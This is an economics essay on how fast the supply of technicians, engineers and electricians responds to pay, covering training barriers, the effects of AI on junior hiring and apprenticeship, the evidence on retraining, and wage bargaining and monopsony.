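The market for petroleum engineers came close to a textbook cobweb after 2000. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn 2018) describes an industry that had hired few engineers since the 1980s and whose remaining engineers were nearing retirement when oil prices rose. Average starting pay, in 2014 dollars, rose from about $65,000 in 1997 to $91,000 in 2009 and $99,000 in 2013. American universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015, with most of the growth between 2008 and 2011. The most common age in the profession fell from nearly 50 to under 30.

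Lynn and colleagues calculate that between 2003 and 2013 the number of working petroleum engineers rose by 2.4 to 5.7 per cent, depending on the survey, for each one per cent rise in their pay. They warn that the figures are imprecise and that a small profession can grow quickly. Employers had warned of a shortage of American engineers, but for several years most new graduates were American.

Then the price of oil collapsed in 2014. Two-thirds of 2015 petroleum engineering graduates found work in the oil and gas industry, compared with 95 per cent a year earlier. More graduates were on the way, because the number of first-year students had jumped by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2012. Mississippi State University, which had reopened its programme in 2014 after almost twenty years, expected 25 students in the autumn of 2015, but 67 came. Three of four department heads who answered a survey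 in March 2015 feared that universities had expanded too far. The graduates did not cause the slump, so this was not a pure cobweb. But high pay during the boom had attracted students, many of whom reached the job market during the slump.

### Lewis's "quasi-bottleneck"

Engineers in a rich country are one test of how fast the supply of skill catches up with demand. The development economist Arthur Lewis (not the Ethan Lewis of the factory studies) considered a more extreme case, an unlimited supply of general workers, in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954). He had in mind countries such as India, Egypt and Jamaica, where far more people wanted work at a subsistence wage than employers would hire, so new industries could expand for years without raising general pay.

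Lewis recognised that the labour surplus was only of unskilled workers. Skilled workers, from masons and electricians to engineers and administrators, might be in short supply at any time. But he wrote that skill was only what Marshall might have called a "quasi-bottleneck", and a very temporary one, because if capital for development was available, "the capitalists or their government" would soon provide facilities to train more people. He thought the real limits were capital and natural resources, and that if these were available the skills would follow, "though perhaps with some time lag".

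Lewis's argument is the strongest classical case against the idea that a scarce skill can stay well paid beside a permanent surplus of workers. It fits the formula above, which implies that technicians' pay settles at a fixed multiple of general pay if general pay stays at subsistence and training is open. But Lewis assumed the training response to simplify a theory of growth, and did not estimate how long it would take. His argument also requires someone other than the trainee to pay for training, because a worker on a subsistence wage cannot go four years without income.

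According to *The Lewis Model After Fifty Years* (Kirkpatrick and Barrientos, 2004), urban wages in many developing countries rose quickly despite surplus labour. Lewis later attributed this to unions and large employers that could restrict recruitment. Such barriers to entry could protect technicians' pay for much longer than a training lag would.

### Enrolment in 2025 and 2026

Companies have recently slowed their hiring of junior software developers, while builders of data centres compete for electricians. If American students respond to these signals as Freeman, and Ryoo and Rosen, found, they should be moving from computing towards the trades.

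Fewer students are choosing computing. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports falling enrolment in the subject alongside the slowdown in entry-level hiring. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose every year from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped by 17 per cent to 555 the next year, according to MarketWatch (2026). Carleton College in Minnesota, where students choose their subject by the end of their second year, has 73 final-year students in computer science and 34 in the year below. Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 per cent.

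These are three institutions, and Carleton's numbers are tiny, but MarketWatch found the same pattern of long growth and sharp decline at large and small colleges across the country. The speed of the decline suggests that students react to their prospects within a year or two, faster than the supply of graduates can change. It does not show which theory is right, since students could be avoiding computing either because junior jobs are scarce today, as in a cobweb, or because they look ahead and expect AI to do the work by 2030. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI among the forces now changing enrolment in technology subjects, along with costs and new limits on federal loans to graduate students.

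The evidence of a move into the trades is weaker. The best national figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. Its *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) showed that enrolment in spring 2026 was 3.1 per cent higher than a year before at community colleges and 1.0 per cent higher in higher education as a whole. Community colleges teach many future electricians and mechanics, usually in courses of two years or less. In the autumn, according to the center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), they were the only type of college still growing, while total enrolment rose by 0.2 per cent.

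But community colleges also teach nursing, business and the first two years of many bachelor's degrees, so their enrolment growth is only a rough sign of interest in technical work. Their figures also miss apprentices who train with a contractor or a union instead of a college. And a rise of three per cent is small given the pay on offer. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) quotes Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, as saying that a technician could make $80,000 to $90,000, or more with long hours. Someone who gave up a janitor's average pay for four years of unpaid training would need to make only about $53,000 a year afterwards to earn an annual return of 8 per cent on the training. With a gap that wide, free entry should fill every training place in the country.

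Newcomers to the trades face the same risk as the petroleum students. Someone who starts a four-year apprenticeship in 2026 because of the data-centre boom will qualify in 2030. If construction continues, the new electricians will bring pay down gradually. If it stops first, they will enter a market that already has too many electricians.

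## What keeps surplus workers from becoming technicians

In the district example, about 350 of the 10,000 general workers would have to retrain to bring technicians' pay down to $55,000. A barrier that excluded nine in ten general workers would still leave 1,000 who could retrain, almost three times that number. It could stop a particular loader from becoming a technician without protecting technicians' pay. To protect that pay permanently, a barrier has to keep out nearly everyone or limit the number of training places regardless of how many people apply.

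### Time, savings and age

According to Saleem, American electricians usually serve an apprenticeship of four to five years before they can get a licence, with about 8,000 hours of paid work and 500 to 900 hours of classes. Federal rules have long required at least 2,000 hours of work in registered apprenticeships measured by time, and recommended 144 hours of classes a year. On its own, the length of training only delays the supply of technicians.

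Lack of savings can keep a worker from training at all. Apprentices earn something while they learn, but full-time students need money to live on. A technician's pay at the plant would repay even a very expensive loan, yet few lenders would offer one because, as Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, they cannot repossess a skill as they could a house. A surplus of workers makes this barrier higher, because unemployment uses up the savings people would need to train, even as it reduces the pay they would give up.

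Public programmes provide only a small part of the training that displaced workers would need to recover their lost pay. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan considered a worker whose yearly earnings fall from $30,000 to $25,000 after a layoff. If retraining earned a 7 per cent return, roughly that of ordinary schooling, making up the loss would take an investment of about $70,000, including about $40,000 in pay given up during training. One fairly typical Texas programme cost $1,300 to $3,000 per person.

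Workers gain less from training as they get older. Jacobson and colleagues described a course that costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year. At 2 per cent interest, it is worth a net $40,000 to a 30-year-old with 35 working years left, and $15,700 to a 50-year-old with 15. But at the plant's pay, training would pay off at both ages. A 50-year-old loader who trained unpaid for four years and then worked for 11 as a technician would have earnings worth about $531,000 today at 8 per cent interest, compared with $349,000 from staying in general work.

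Older workers still enrol much less often. In Jacobson and colleagues' sample from Washington State, laid-off men aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to enrol in a community college course than similar men aged 55 to 60, while those aged 35 to 39 were only 6 points more likely. Older people who did enrol learned about as well as younger ones. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (2003), by the same economists, found that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 8 per cent for men aged 35 and over and 10 per cent for women of that age. The return to society was below 2 per cent for the men after counting the earnings they gave up to study, and about 11 per cent for older workers assuming they gave up none. The higher figure is closer to the truth in a deep glut, when many students would otherwise be unemployed. Age may keep some older workers from becoming technicians,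 but it does not stop the supply of technicians from growing as long as younger people can train instead.

### Location, aptitude, licences and places

A laid-off packer may live hours from the nearest plant that needs a technician, or from the nearest college that teaches the skill. Moving costs money, and a house in a declining town sells for little. Distance mostly delays growth in the local supply of technicians, because people elsewhere can train and employers can pay technicians to travel, as data-centre developers do.

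Some people could not learn to diagnose a control system whatever the pay. Their number is hard to measure, because people who could learn may also choose not to. Among laid-off men under 35 in the Washington sample, 43 per cent of those who took courses had some education beyond high school, compared with 28 per cent of those who did not. Past schooling may indicate ability, or just ease in a classroom. Not knowing about the courses seems a less likely reason for not enrolling, since a randomised trial in 1996 found that posting information about training to people with recent work experience did not raise enrolment.

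Very few laid-off workers took enough courses to learn a new trade. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) covers about 97,000 people, of whom about 16,000 earned any college credits. Its figures imply that fewer than 3 per cent came close to a two-year degree, and many of those were studying non-technical subjects. The district needs 3.5 per cent of its general workers. But most of the workers in the study paid for their own courses, and few can have expected a rise of $60,000 a year.

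Licences affect electricians more than robot programmers, who can usually work in a plant without one. An exam that anyone may take only delays entry, but a rule requiring applicants to have worked thousands of hours under a qualified electrician gives employers control over entry, because nobody can collect the hours without a job. *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 1,830 American construction firms, half of which said that candidates lacked the skills, certificates or licences they needed. More than eight in ten had raised base pay by at least as much as the year before. An official of the contractors' association that ran the survey told Green that higher wages only move the same electricians between employers. That is true for a single building project, but over five years higher pay can also attract apprentices if there are places for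 them.

A shortage of training places can limit the supply of technicians for much longer, however many people apply. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, notes that technical and health courses often cost colleges more to run than other courses. If a college receives the same money for every student, it has little reason to expand the more expensive ones. Instructors also have to come from the technicians who are already scarce. If each could teach ten people at a time, training 350 at once would take 35 of the district's 1,000 technicians away from the plants, making the shortage worse until the trainees qualified.

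### Why employers train too few people

Employers control many of the training places, and they have a reason to offer too few. The economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are equally useful to other employers, from specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. Programming a common make of robot is a general skill, while knowing the quirks of one plant's production line is a specific skill. An employer can recover part of the cost of teaching a specific skill because no rival would pay extra for it. But if rivals would pay the full value of a general skill, an employer who paid to teach it would get nothing back.

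Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms invest too little in general training when they fear poaching. Becker, however, concluded that the trainee would pay for general training by accepting low wages during it, so the employer would lose nothing if the trainee left. This fails if trainees cannot live on the low wage or the law forbids it.

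Suppose the plant trains a loader for four years at the usual wage of $40,000 a year, and the loader's work brings in $15,000 a year less than the wage and the instructor's time cost. The training then costs the plant $60,000. The plant cannot recover any of that if rivals would pay the new technician the full $100,000 a year that the skill is worth. The loader could cover the cost instead by working for $25,000 a year during the training, but few people with a family could live on that.

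In the late 1990s, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied that employers often do pay for general training. Many German firms train apprentices in widely recognised skills at a net cost to themselves. Acemoglu and Pischke argued that rival employers don't bid wages up to a trained worker's full value, because they may not know how good the worker is or the worker may find it hard to change jobs. An employer therefore pays workers somewhat less than they are worth, and has a reason to train them if that gap grows with skill. If the plant gains $2,000 a year from employing a loader and $12,000 from employing a technician, it earns an extra $10,000 a year by training the loader. It recovers the $60,000 in six years, ignoring interest, if the technician stays that long.

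This argument is weakest during a severe shortage. Employers then search harder for technicians and offer them pay closer to their full value, so the gap that funds training shrinks when the district most needs trainees. Public money can fund the training instead. Garicano gives the example of Singapore, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training.

### When machines take over the junior work

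Trainees can also cover the cost of their training by doing simple work while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, which covers the lawyer's salary while an older colleague explains the difficult clauses. In a plant, a newcomer might lubricate machines, record readings and run routine tests beside an experienced technician. If machines do that work, the plant loses its reason to employ someone who is still learning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts more mechanics but fewer maintenance workers, who do the simpler tasks, which suggests that plants will have less of this work for trainees.

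Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the bargain between a trainer and a trainee. The trainee has no money to pay for lessons, cannot credibly promise to pay later, and can leave at any time and sell the skills learned so far. The trainer therefore teaches gradually, always holding back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile.

A simplified version shows where their main result comes from. Let X be the yearly output of a fully trained worker, r the rate at which both sides discount the future, and T the length of training in years. The trainee works unpaid until the end and then earns X. With t years still to go, the trainee will stay only if leaving now would bring in no more than the discounted value of waiting. The trainer can therefore teach enough for this much output, and no more:

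trainee's output with t years to go = X × exp(−r × t)

The trainer keeps this output during training. Added up over the T years and discounted to the start, it comes to:

trainer's gain = X × T × exp(−r × T)

Longer training gives the trainer more years of free work, but the trainee has to start at a lower output. The trainer gains most when the length of training, T, is 1/r, and the trainee then starts with an output of X/e, or about 37 per cent of X. If X is $100,000 and r is 25 per cent (a high rate, chosen to give a four-year apprenticeship), the trainee starts at about $36,800 and the trainer gains about $147,000, before the cost of teaching.

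Suppose a machine can do work worth $60,000 a year almost for free. A trainee who produces less than that is of no use to the trainer, who must first teach the trainee enough to produce $60,000 a year. That leaves less to teach afterward, so the training lasts about two years instead of four.

| Machine's output alone | Trained worker's output | Ratio | Years of training | Trainer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
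| $36,800 or less | $100,000 | 2.72 or more | 4.0 | $147,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.67 | 2.0 | $123,000 |
| $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.11 | 0.4 | $38,000 |
| $60,000 | $200,000 | 3.33 | 4.0 | $294,000 |

If teaching took $50,000 worth of the trainer's time, nobody would offer training in the third case. In the last case, AI also doubles what a trained worker can produce, so training becomes more profitable than before AI. Garicano and Rayo call the ratio in the table the expertise leverage ratio, and show that training is at least as profitable as before AI whenever this ratio is above e. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the value of an expert and the value of what AI can do alone.

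Training could survive below that ratio if trainees could commit to working for lower pay after they qualify, or if governments offered loans or grants. Universities could also train students past the level that machines have reached before they look for work. In the plant, much depends on whether machines can do the physical part of junior maintenance. Software that records readings removes some of a newcomer's useful work, but people still have to do physical tasks such as opening a gearbox.

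Garicano and Rayo consider one trainer and one trainee, while Ide's model has many of each. In Ide's model, automation can weaken training even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because the best experts need fewer juniors once machines do the routine tasks. Some juniors then learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. The opposite happens if machines save enough supervision time for each top expert to take on more juniors in total. Even without automation, places with the best experts can be scarce in the model, because pay cannot fall below zero and more juniors want to work unpaid for these experts than they can take.

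### Is junior hiring falling?

Researchers have looked for this loss of junior jobs mainly in office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP payroll records for millions of American workers to compare jobs that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or speed up many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) gives their latest figures. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in exposed jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

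Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, as would be expected if training places were being lost. The fall in hiring was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice. Technicians learn much of their skill through practice, so AI may threaten them less than it threatens newcomers who have not yet had that practice.

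Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. They argue that interest rates do not fully explain it, because it kept widening long after rates peaked.

The most awkward objection comes from earlier recessions. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government employment records to compare young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16 per cent on this measure. But the same industries had shown falls of about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. A household survey showed a fall of about 12 per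 cent, but when Meng and Chen gave small groups of workers as much weight as large ones, the fall was only 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, but recently their employment has held up. This could be an effect of AI, or it could reflect employers keeping experienced staff and putting off recruitment in an uncertain market. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that finds no fall in early-career jobs linked to AI adoption, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. None of this evidence deals directly with factory apprentices.

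### What retraining has achieved

Retraining courses can raise earnings, but the gain depends heavily on the subject. In 2002, Jacobson and colleagues linked the college transcripts of laid-off workers in Washington State to their earnings before and after they lost their jobs. The workers had been laid off between 1990 and 1994 from jobs they had held for at least three years. A year of technical, health, mathematics or science courses raised long-term earnings by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women. Other courses, such as sales, social science and basic skills, had little or no effect.

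These workers chose their own courses, so the comparison could be misleading. Jacobson and colleagues allowed for each worker's earlier earnings and their trend, but students still had unusually low earnings before they enrolled, which suggests that the estimates are if anything too low. Only about a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay. The rest came from more work, which in a surplus may come at the expense of other job-seekers. Even the women's 29 per cent gain would add only $11,600 a year to pay of $40,000, while the gap between general workers and technicians in the plant is $60,000.

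Randomised trials, which assign people to training by lottery, show smaller gains. *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, published by the AI company Anthropic, combined 56 such American trials. An offer of training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 a person.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) finds larger gains from the main federal training programme in the United States. It matches about 108,000 periods of training with similar workers who received only help in finding a job. Training raised the earnings of workers from jobs highly exposed to AI by about $1,470 a quarter. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive job gained 29 per cent less than those who trained for more general work. A revised version extends the data to 2024 and finds that gains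 for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mostly because trainees moved to less exposed occupations.

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is about twelve times the average in the randomised trials. Part of the difference may come from strong demand for labour in the years that produced most of the gain. The 2025 version also included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, so people who trained but found no steady job do not lower its estimate. Case workers decided who could train, and may have chosen people who were likely to do well.

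*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is a less encouraging analysis of the same federal programme. It covers more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that participants rarely moved to work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field, and a packer who does so does not ease a shortage of technicians. Participants' pay may have risen partly because it was recovering from an unusually low point. This study measured how routine a job is, while Hyman and colleagues measured how much of it AI could do, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

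Workers' ability to change jobs also depends on more than training. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations by how well their workers could cope with a change of job. Of the 34.7 million people in the occupations most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in the half rated better able to cope. About 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to move.

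### Shortages that displaced workers do not fill

Laid-off workers often find that the jobs most like their old ones are disappearing too. In *Automation will continue to displace workers*, a University of Essex briefing, Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2026) used several decades of German data on 126 occupations to estimate how much employment in each responds to pay. Their model accounts for which moves workers actually make between occupations and for how shocks tend to hit similar occupations together. They checked it against changes in pay and employment from 1985 to 2010, then combined it with expert ratings of automation risk to project future changes.

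Healthcare and education responded least, because they require long training, particular qualifications and often a sense of vocation. As demand shifts towards them, the model projects higher pay for existing staff and little growth in jobs. Factory workers had few other jobs they could move into, which pushed down pay in the jobs they were leaving. The plant's packers are in a similar position, since the job most like theirs is loading, which machines can also take over.

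Some jobs that are hard to automate are easier to enter than others. The briefing contrasts medicine, where the supply of workers is constrained, with interior construction, where it is elastic and employment can grow with demand. Electricians and industrial mechanics probably fall between the two because they need years of practice but no medical degree. A surplus of general workers could therefore eventually reduce their pay if colleges and employers opened enough training places. Böhm and colleagues recommend that governments pay for more training places in shortage occupations and support workers who cannot realistically move, for example with wage subsidies in the areas hit hardest.

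## Outside options and the technician's bargaining position

If these barriers hold and no surplus worker can do a technician's job, the plant and each technician still have to agree on pay, and there is usually a range of rates that both would accept. The plant would pay more if the alternative were losing the technician, and the technician would take less if the other jobs available were worse. A surplus of general workers can shift that range even if none of them becomes a technician.

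### Dividing the surplus

Economists often describe the settlement with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash:

pay = b + k × (p − b)

Here p is the technician's value to the plant, and b is the technician's outside option, the pay the best job elsewhere would offer. The surplus, p − b, is what the two sides gain by staying together. The technician's share of it, k, lies between 0 and 1.

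A technician who is worth $120,000 a year to a plant and whose skill is portable, like Becker's general skills, might get a $90,000 offer from another plant. If the technician wins half of the $30,000 difference, pay settles at $105,000. If a glut of general workers then cuts their pay from $40,000 to $34,000, the other plant's offer stays the same, and so does the technician's pay.

A second technician knows only one custom-built line that no other plant uses. This person's best alternative is general work at $40,000, so pay settles at $80,000. When the surplus of general workers cuts general pay to $34,000, the technician's pay falls to $77,000. That $3,000 drop is half the drop in loaders' pay, even though no loader could do the technician's job.

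The size of the effect depends on k. The table repeats the calculation with k at 0.1, which is closer to what studies of real firms find.

| Technician's best alternative | Pay if k is 0.5 | Pay if k is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another plant at $90,000 | $105,000 | $93,000 |
| General work at $40,000 | $80,000 | $48,000 |
| General work at $34,000 | $77,000 | $42,600 |

Technicians who win only a small share of the surplus are paid little more than their outside option, so they are the most exposed if that option is general work. (These figures hold p constant. If cheaper loaders also raised the second technician's value to the plant by $6,000, pay would not fall at all when k is 0.5.)

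Most technicians fall between the two cases. Suppose that technicians who leave expect to spend a tenth of their time in general work while they look for another post, and the rest in technical jobs with pay set by the same formula. With k at 0.5, technicians earn about $112,700, and the glut lowers their pay by about $550. With k at 0.1, they earn about $82,100, and the glut lowers their pay by about $2,800, almost half of what a loader loses. In this example, a glut can lower pay even for a portable skill because technicians expect to do some general work between jobs.

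### Unemployment as a fallback

Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested whether the value of being out of work affects the pay of people with jobs. They used four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, that raised unemployment benefits for workers in some pay ranges but not in others. The 1985 reform raised some benefits by up to 28 per cent. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so higher benefits improve the fallback even for workers who choose to leave.

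With k at 0.1 and a tenth of the time after a job ends spent out of work, the formula predicts that each extra dollar of benefit raises pay by 48 cents. The prediction falls to 24 cents after allowing for people who do not claim and for benefits that run out. Jäger and colleagues compared the pay of workers whose benefits had risen with that of similar workers whose benefits had not, and found an effect of less than one cent. Their preferred estimate rules out anything above three cents. The result was the same for low-paid workers, those likely to be unemployed for a long time, and people newly hired out of unemployment.

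On this evidence, the $2,800 loss in the last example would probably be much smaller or not occur at all. But the study did not test the custom-built line. A benefit is temporary income, whereas a technician without a portable skill might earn a general worker's pay for the rest of a career. The reforms also raised benefits, and employers may respond differently when workers' alternatives get worse.

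Jäger and colleagues suggest two explanations that matter for the plant. Workers may use offers from other employers to bargain, in which case how they would fare without a job has little effect on their pay. Or neither side may seriously threaten to end the relationship, only to hold out, and then pay depends on what a delay costs each of them.

### Offers from other employers

Outside offers are hard to study because a worker who receives one is often becoming more valuable to their current employer too. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, separated the two effects by using the fact that people hear about jobs from former colleagues. When a firm that employs someone's old colleagues starts hiring, that person learns of more openings than a coworker with different contacts, although their skills are equally in demand.

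In monthly Danish records from 2008 to 2016, ten extra new positions at firms employing a worker's former coworkers made that worker about 15 per cent more likely to change employer that month. They also raised average earnings by about $50 over the year. The average is small because most people did not renegotiate their pay. If all the gain went to those who did, their base pay rose by 11 per cent, which Caldwell and Harmon consider an overestimate. People who stayed with their employer gained about a fifth as much as those who moved.

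The effect for professionals was twice that for technicians and nearly five times that for the least skilled group. The Danish category of technicians is broader than the plant's and includes many office jobs. Openings in other regions led some people to move but did not raise the pay of those who stayed, perhaps because employers doubted that they would relocate. An offer from a distant plant may therefore give little bargaining power to a technician whose manager knows that the family is settled.

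In *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 workers. They asked the firms about four groups of staff, including people in the job each firm found hardest to fill, which ranged from management and IT to technicians and service work. About half the firms would adjust base pay to recruit someone new to the labour market, but nearly all would do so for the hard-to-fill job. More than 80 per cent would raise the pay of an existing employee in such a job who had an outside offer.

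If an experienced employee had an outside offer, the typical firm would raise their pay by only about 6 per cent, or 10 per cent for a manager. Only 9 per cent of the workers who had received an offer in the past six months took it, and 13 per cent of those who stayed got a raise. At the plant, 6 per cent would be $6,000, far less than the half share of the surplus in the example. The employer also knows less than the formula assumes, since 69 per cent of the personnel managers said that their firm had only general information about market pay and did not know what particular rivals paid.

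When people have two jobs, a raise in one improves their fallback in the other. According to *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, better pay in the second job raised pay in the main job mostly for the best-paid quarter of workers. The lowest-paid quarter got no significant raise and were more likely to quit. If technicians are in the top group and loaders in the bottom one, outside offers raise technicians' pay in their current jobs, while loaders have to change jobs to benefit.

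### Rare skills and few employers

Fewer people can replace a technician with a rare skill, but fewer employers may want that skill. Someone who can program a common make of robot may have thirty possible employers in a district, while someone whose skill is understanding one paper mill's drying section may have none besides that mill.

Caldwell and Danieli (*Outside Options in the Labor Market*, 2022) measured workers' outside options using German records. Their index, which does not use pay data, rises when similar workers are spread over many kinds of job, industry and place. They estimated that having 10 per cent more options raises pay by 1.7 per cent. Better-educated workers had more options only because they were willing to work further from home. Otherwise they would have had fewer than less-educated workers, probably because their skills are more tied to particular industries. A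 controls engineer who will not work far from home may therefore have a worse bargaining position than their qualifications suggest.

Economists call an employer's power over pay monopsony. They measure it by how many workers a firm would lose if it paid less. If a 10 per cent pay cut would drive away 20 per cent of the staff, the elasticity of labour supply to that firm is 2. A firm that sets one rate for everyone in a job, and cares only about profit, would then pay:

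pay = worker's value × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

In their review *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) find that most estimates of the elasticity of labor supply to a firm lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. For a technician worth $120,000 to a firm, an elasticity of 2 implies pay of $80,000, and the range from 1 to 4 implies $60,000 to $96,000. Firms often pay more, because minimum wages, union agreements and the concern that low pay reduces effort also limit how low they can set pay.

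In randomised pay experiments among Uber drivers, reported in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen found that drivers who could also work for a rival platform were nearly twice as responsive to Uber's pay as those who could not. By the formula, access to that one rival cut the gap between drivers' value and their pay from 68 per cent to about 50 per cent. In Australia, Leigh (2023), in *How uncompetitive markets hurt workers*, reports that employment is twice as concentrated among a few firms in inner regional areas as in major cities, and three times as concentrated in remote areas. Wages grew more slowly where concentration rose. Automated plants are often outside large cities because land is cheaper there, so their technicians may have few local alternatives.

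Contracts can narrow the choice further. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving, and a no-poach agreement is a promise between employers not to hire each other's staff. If a non-compete clause stops the first technician from taking the $90,000 job, and general work is the only alternative, pay falls from $105,000 to $80,000. The technician's pay then also depends on general pay, so a surplus of general workers can lower it, as it can for someone whose skill is useful at only one plant.

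These restrictions are common. The monopsony review describes no-poach rules between branches of the same fast-food chain, non-compete clauses even in places where courts will not enforce them, and documented collusion over pay among technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, proposed to ban most non-compete clauses, but federal courts have challenged its authority to do so. Agencies that supply temporary staff may also forbid their clients to hire those workers directly, which would keep a contract technician who has had a good year at a plant from taking a permanent job there.

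### What the plant can do without its technicians

The employer has outside options too, and they limit p. The plant will not pay a technician more than it would cost to get the work done another way, however much the work is worth. If a contractor would do the technician's job for $1,000 a day and the plant needs 110 days a year, p cannot exceed $110,000. For a technician with an outside offer of $90,000 and k at 0.5, pay falls from $105,000 to $100,000, even if the plant never calls the contractor.

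The plant could also call in the company that made the machines. Its engineers know the equipment better than anyone, but they serve many plants and may take a day to arrive. The plant sells $20 million of output a year, or about $55,000 a day, so three extra days of waiting a year would cost more than a technician's salary. The maker's engineers are therefore a better substitute for a technician in planned overhauls than in sudden breakdowns.

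Remote support removes most of the travelling time. An engineer can read the controller's fault log from elsewhere and tell someone on site which part to swap. One engineer can therefore cover many plants, which adds to the supply of technical skill without training anyone. But the engineer still needs someone in the plant to swap the part, and a general worker can do that.

A surplus of general workers can lower a technician's pay, even if the technician's skill is fully portable, when a general worker with remote support can do the job. Suppose a remote contract costs $60,000 a year and a loader with some extra instruction costs $40,000, so the plant can replace a technician for $100,000. With the same $90,000 outside offer and the same k, the technician earns $95,000. If a surplus cuts the loader's pay to $34,000, replacing the technician costs $94,000 and the technician's pay falls to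 $92,000. Pay cannot fall below $90,000 as long as technicians can earn that at another plant.

These alternatives to the plant's own technicians all use people with the same scarce skill. In a shortage, contractors raise their rates and the machine maker's engineers are busy elsewhere, so the plant's alternatives get worse as the technicians' get better. Supervisors who used to be technicians are an exception because the plant already employs them, but few plants have more than a handful.

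### Stopping the line

Workers can also bargain together and threaten to stop work. The plant sells $20 million of output a year, or about $385,000 a week. If its 20 technicians strike and the line stops, the plant saves about $38,000 a week in their pay but goes on paying for the machines, the building and, at least at first, the 200 general workers. It loses about nine dollars for each dollar the technicians give up. A 20 per cent raise for the whole crew would cost $400,000 a year, about as much as the plant loses in eight days of a strike.

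A strike by general workers would stop the line too. But when general workers are plentiful, the manager could replace them within days, unless the law, a union agreement or a picket line prevented it. Technicians have a stronger bargaining position because they are harder to replace, so a stoppage they caused would last longer.

Killingsworth's *Industrial Relations and Automation* (1962) describes both the strength and the weakness of flight engineers' bargaining position at US airlines. Their 1961 strike shut down most of the major airlines, because a plane could not fly without its standard cockpit crew and the engineers had their own union. Yet their skill had already lost much of its value, since jets did automatically much of what the engineers had done on older planes. Pilots wanted the third cockpit seat for one of their own, and the public bodies that studied the dispute mostly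 favoured the pilots.

Navigators lost even that power because small computers could do all their work on some overseas flights. When their union threatened to strike, the only real issue left was severance pay. The settlement was generous and there was no strike.

Factory technicians usually had less freedom to act alone. Killingsworth found that in industries such as cars and rubber, one union typically represented production and maintenance workers together, under contracts that banned strikes while they ran. The skilled trades still resisted changes to their jobs. Ford tried to combine duties from seven trades into a single job maintaining automated equipment. It succeeded in one new plant. In another, it gave up the new job title in return for the right to assign tradesmen across the old boundaries. In a long-established plant, the union refused, with strong support from the tradesmen.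 Killingsworth explained the resistance by the workers' years of training and the difficulty of moving to a job with similar pay and status. Because their skill was only partly portable, keeping their job intact mattered more to them than to a loader.

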